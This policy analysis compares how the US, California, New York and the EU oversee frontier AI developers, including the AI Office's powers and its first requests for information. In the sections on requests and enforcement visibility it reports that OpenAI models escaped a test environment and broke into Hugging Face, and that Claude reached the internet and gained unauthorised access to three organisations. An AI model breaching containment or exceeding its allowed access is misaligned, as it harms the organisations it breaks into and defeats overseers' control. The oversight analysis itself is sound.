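The Trump administration prefers agreements with companies to binding rules. Its main agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dates from 29 September 2026. At the launch, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed it. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

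Officials met the six companies in early December and set deadlines. The companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies also set January dates for reviews by their boards, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The order is odd because the companies are to choose their auditors a month before the deadline for setting standards for the controls those auditors may examine.

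On paper, the accord goes further than SB 53 or the RAISE Act, neither of which requires an outside audit, but it has no penalty for companies that miss a deadline. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. Until it does, the accord remains at the first of the five stages.

The Federal Trade Commission already has legal powers over the same companies. In October 2026 it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about recent safety incidents, Axios reported (Curi, 2026, *Scoop*). OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). The agency was acting as a consumer protection regulator, under general law that predates any rule on frontier models. It can also sue companies for deceiving the public, so a signatory that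 falsely claimed in public to have met the accord's terms might still face a case.

### EU duties and the Code of Practice

The EU is the only one of these governments that has both binding duties on frontier models and an agency that has visibly begun to check compliance. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act omitted these duties, but negotiators added them, and they have applied since 2 August 2025. Makers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce dangers that include large-scale cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and loss of human control. Makers of models already on sale by August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

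The Code of Practice turns these duties into more specific steps. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025 with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A company that signs this chapter agrees to write a safety framework, report on each model before releasing it, and tell the AI Office about serious incidents, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. SB 53 requires a similar framework, but California can mostly enforce only what the company has written, while the AI Office can challenge the framework's contents as inadequate under the Act.

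Signing the code is voluntary. Companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, and Meta is the best-known company to refuse. Companies that don't sign must prove compliance some other way and can expect more requests for information, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026).

### What the AI Office can do

For the first year the AI Office could only talk to companies. Since 2 August 2026 it can demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The company in the earlier example, with the equivalent of $20 billion in revenue, could therefore be fined up to about $600 million. Article 101 of the Act sets the same 3% ceiling for companies that withhold information or refuse access to a model, although Christoph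 gives it as 1%.

The European Commission has unusually strong powers to evaluate models. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), its officials can demand a model's source code and weights, and any level of access that the company gives its own employees. They can make the company switch off logging of the testers' activity so that it can't learn which weaknesses they were looking for. Outside experts may do the testing, and the Commission must consider whether they have had contracts with any provider in the previous 12 months.

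Before the Commission can fine a company, it must formally open proceedings, send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. If the danger is urgent and the Commission makes an initial finding of a breach that risks serious damage, it can order interim measures without waiting for these steps, including keeping a model off the EU market.

The office has few people for such work. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, citing a parliamentary answer, that it employs more than 140 people. Just over 40 of them are in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. That is far more than the 0.4 of a post that Colorado budgeted for its law, but the unit may have to examine several companies' most advanced models at once, and the 2026 amendments have also made the office responsible for many products built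 on them. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A panel of 60 independent experts also advises the office and can alert it to systemic risks, according to the European Commission.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office first used its new powers on 24 August 2026, although some accounts put the date as late as 1 September. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, gives the August date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* supports him, reporting on 26 August that the Commission had used its powers "this week".

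Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told Euractiv that some makers of the most advanced models had received questions. The office asked how they stopped people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored use after release. It did not ask every provider, because it had already been in close contact with some of them. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules. These companies had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for failing to reply.

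Two incidents from the summer soon became the main subject. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then reported that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Euronews report that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded answers by 12 October.

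The Commission asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*). Members of the expert panel contributed questions. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

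No formal proceeding or fine had followed by 6 December 2026. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, perhaps that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

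A case would have to overcome the Act's general exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, since both incidents happened during tests. The exemption does not cover testing in "real world conditions", but that phrase refers to planned trials outside a laboratory, so it does not fit an escape well. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could instead count as failures of risk assessment. That argument is stronger if the models were versions of ones already on sale, because the duty to assess risk would then apply to them anyway. Lawyers who spoke to the press in October doubted that the Act reached that far.

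### What each enforcer can see for itself

The escapes help show how much an authority can learn without a company's help. No regulator was watching when the OpenAI models left their test environment. The public learned of the breach because OpenAI disclosed it, and OpenAI also notified the EU under the AI Act, according to Euractiv.

In California, the attorney general can compare a company's published framework with its report on each model, and can test the released model as any customer could. To learn what happens inside the company, the state depends on reports, staff who come forward, or an investigation with subpoenas. SB 53 requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks of models they use internally, which is more than the public sees. But the law defines reportable incidents narrowly. Loss of control counts only if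 it causes death or injury. Deceiving the developer counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI may therefore have had no duty to report the Hugging Face breach to California. SB 53 also exempts incident reports from public records requests, so outsiders can't check whether it did.

New York's office will rely on the same kinds of documents from January, and it will get incident reports sooner. The accord gives the federal government no legal right to inspect anything. Auditors may see a great deal, but the companies hire them, so they have some reason to be lenient to keep their clients. New York City's hiring law has the same weakness.

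Only the AI Office has an express power to test a model itself. It can question the model and run it without some of its safeguards to see how it behaves. But it must first know that the model exists, and it relies on developers to report their most advanced models during development. It has no independent way to measure how much computing a company has used. Nor can it reconstruct a past incident by testing the current model. For that, the office needs the company's logs, and the company decides what to log and how long to keep it. The office's confidential channel for insiders could help fill these gaps.

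### Dialogue first, or the full powers?

According to the European Commission, the AI Office calls its technical discussions with companies "a first tool of choice" and uses formal powers when these discussions are not enough. This makes practical sense. Most relevant companies have signed the code, and their engineers know far more about the models than 40 officials can find out on their own. A company that expects every admission to be used as evidence will have its lawyers write the answers. Discussions can also lead to binding results, because the Commission can accept a company's commitments on a systemic risk and make them legally enforceable.

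An early defeat could also do lasting damage. If the Commission fined OpenAI over the escape and a court held that the research exemption applied, every developer would know that the Act didn't cover its internal testing. By waiting, the Commission can gather facts and choose a better case.

Those who want faster action point out that dialogue has already been tried. Companies and officials held these discussions for a year before August 2026, and the escapes happened at the end of that year. When the two companies then volunteered documents, the office found the documents inadequate. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. In November three policy groups, supported by two members of the Parliament and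 researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where needed. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify companies' declared computing use and test results, Uuk reported.

Before the office's powers began, Christoph wrote that if its first discussions produced only vague assurances, companies would draw conclusions about how willing it was to confront them. He cites the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, as a precedent. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the law's duties taking effect for the largest platforms. It imposed no fines in the first year, but Christoph argues that platforms began to take compliance more seriously.

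The comparison supports opening proceedings early more than it supports fining early. It doesn't settle which company to pursue. The escapes are more alarming, but the missing summaries of training data would make a simpler first case. The Act plainly requires the summaries, the research exemption doesn't cover a model that is already on sale, and an official can establish the breach by looking at the company's website. The office can also demand access to a model for evaluation without opening proceedings or accusing anyone. Using that power on one or two released models would show whether companies' own test results are reliable.
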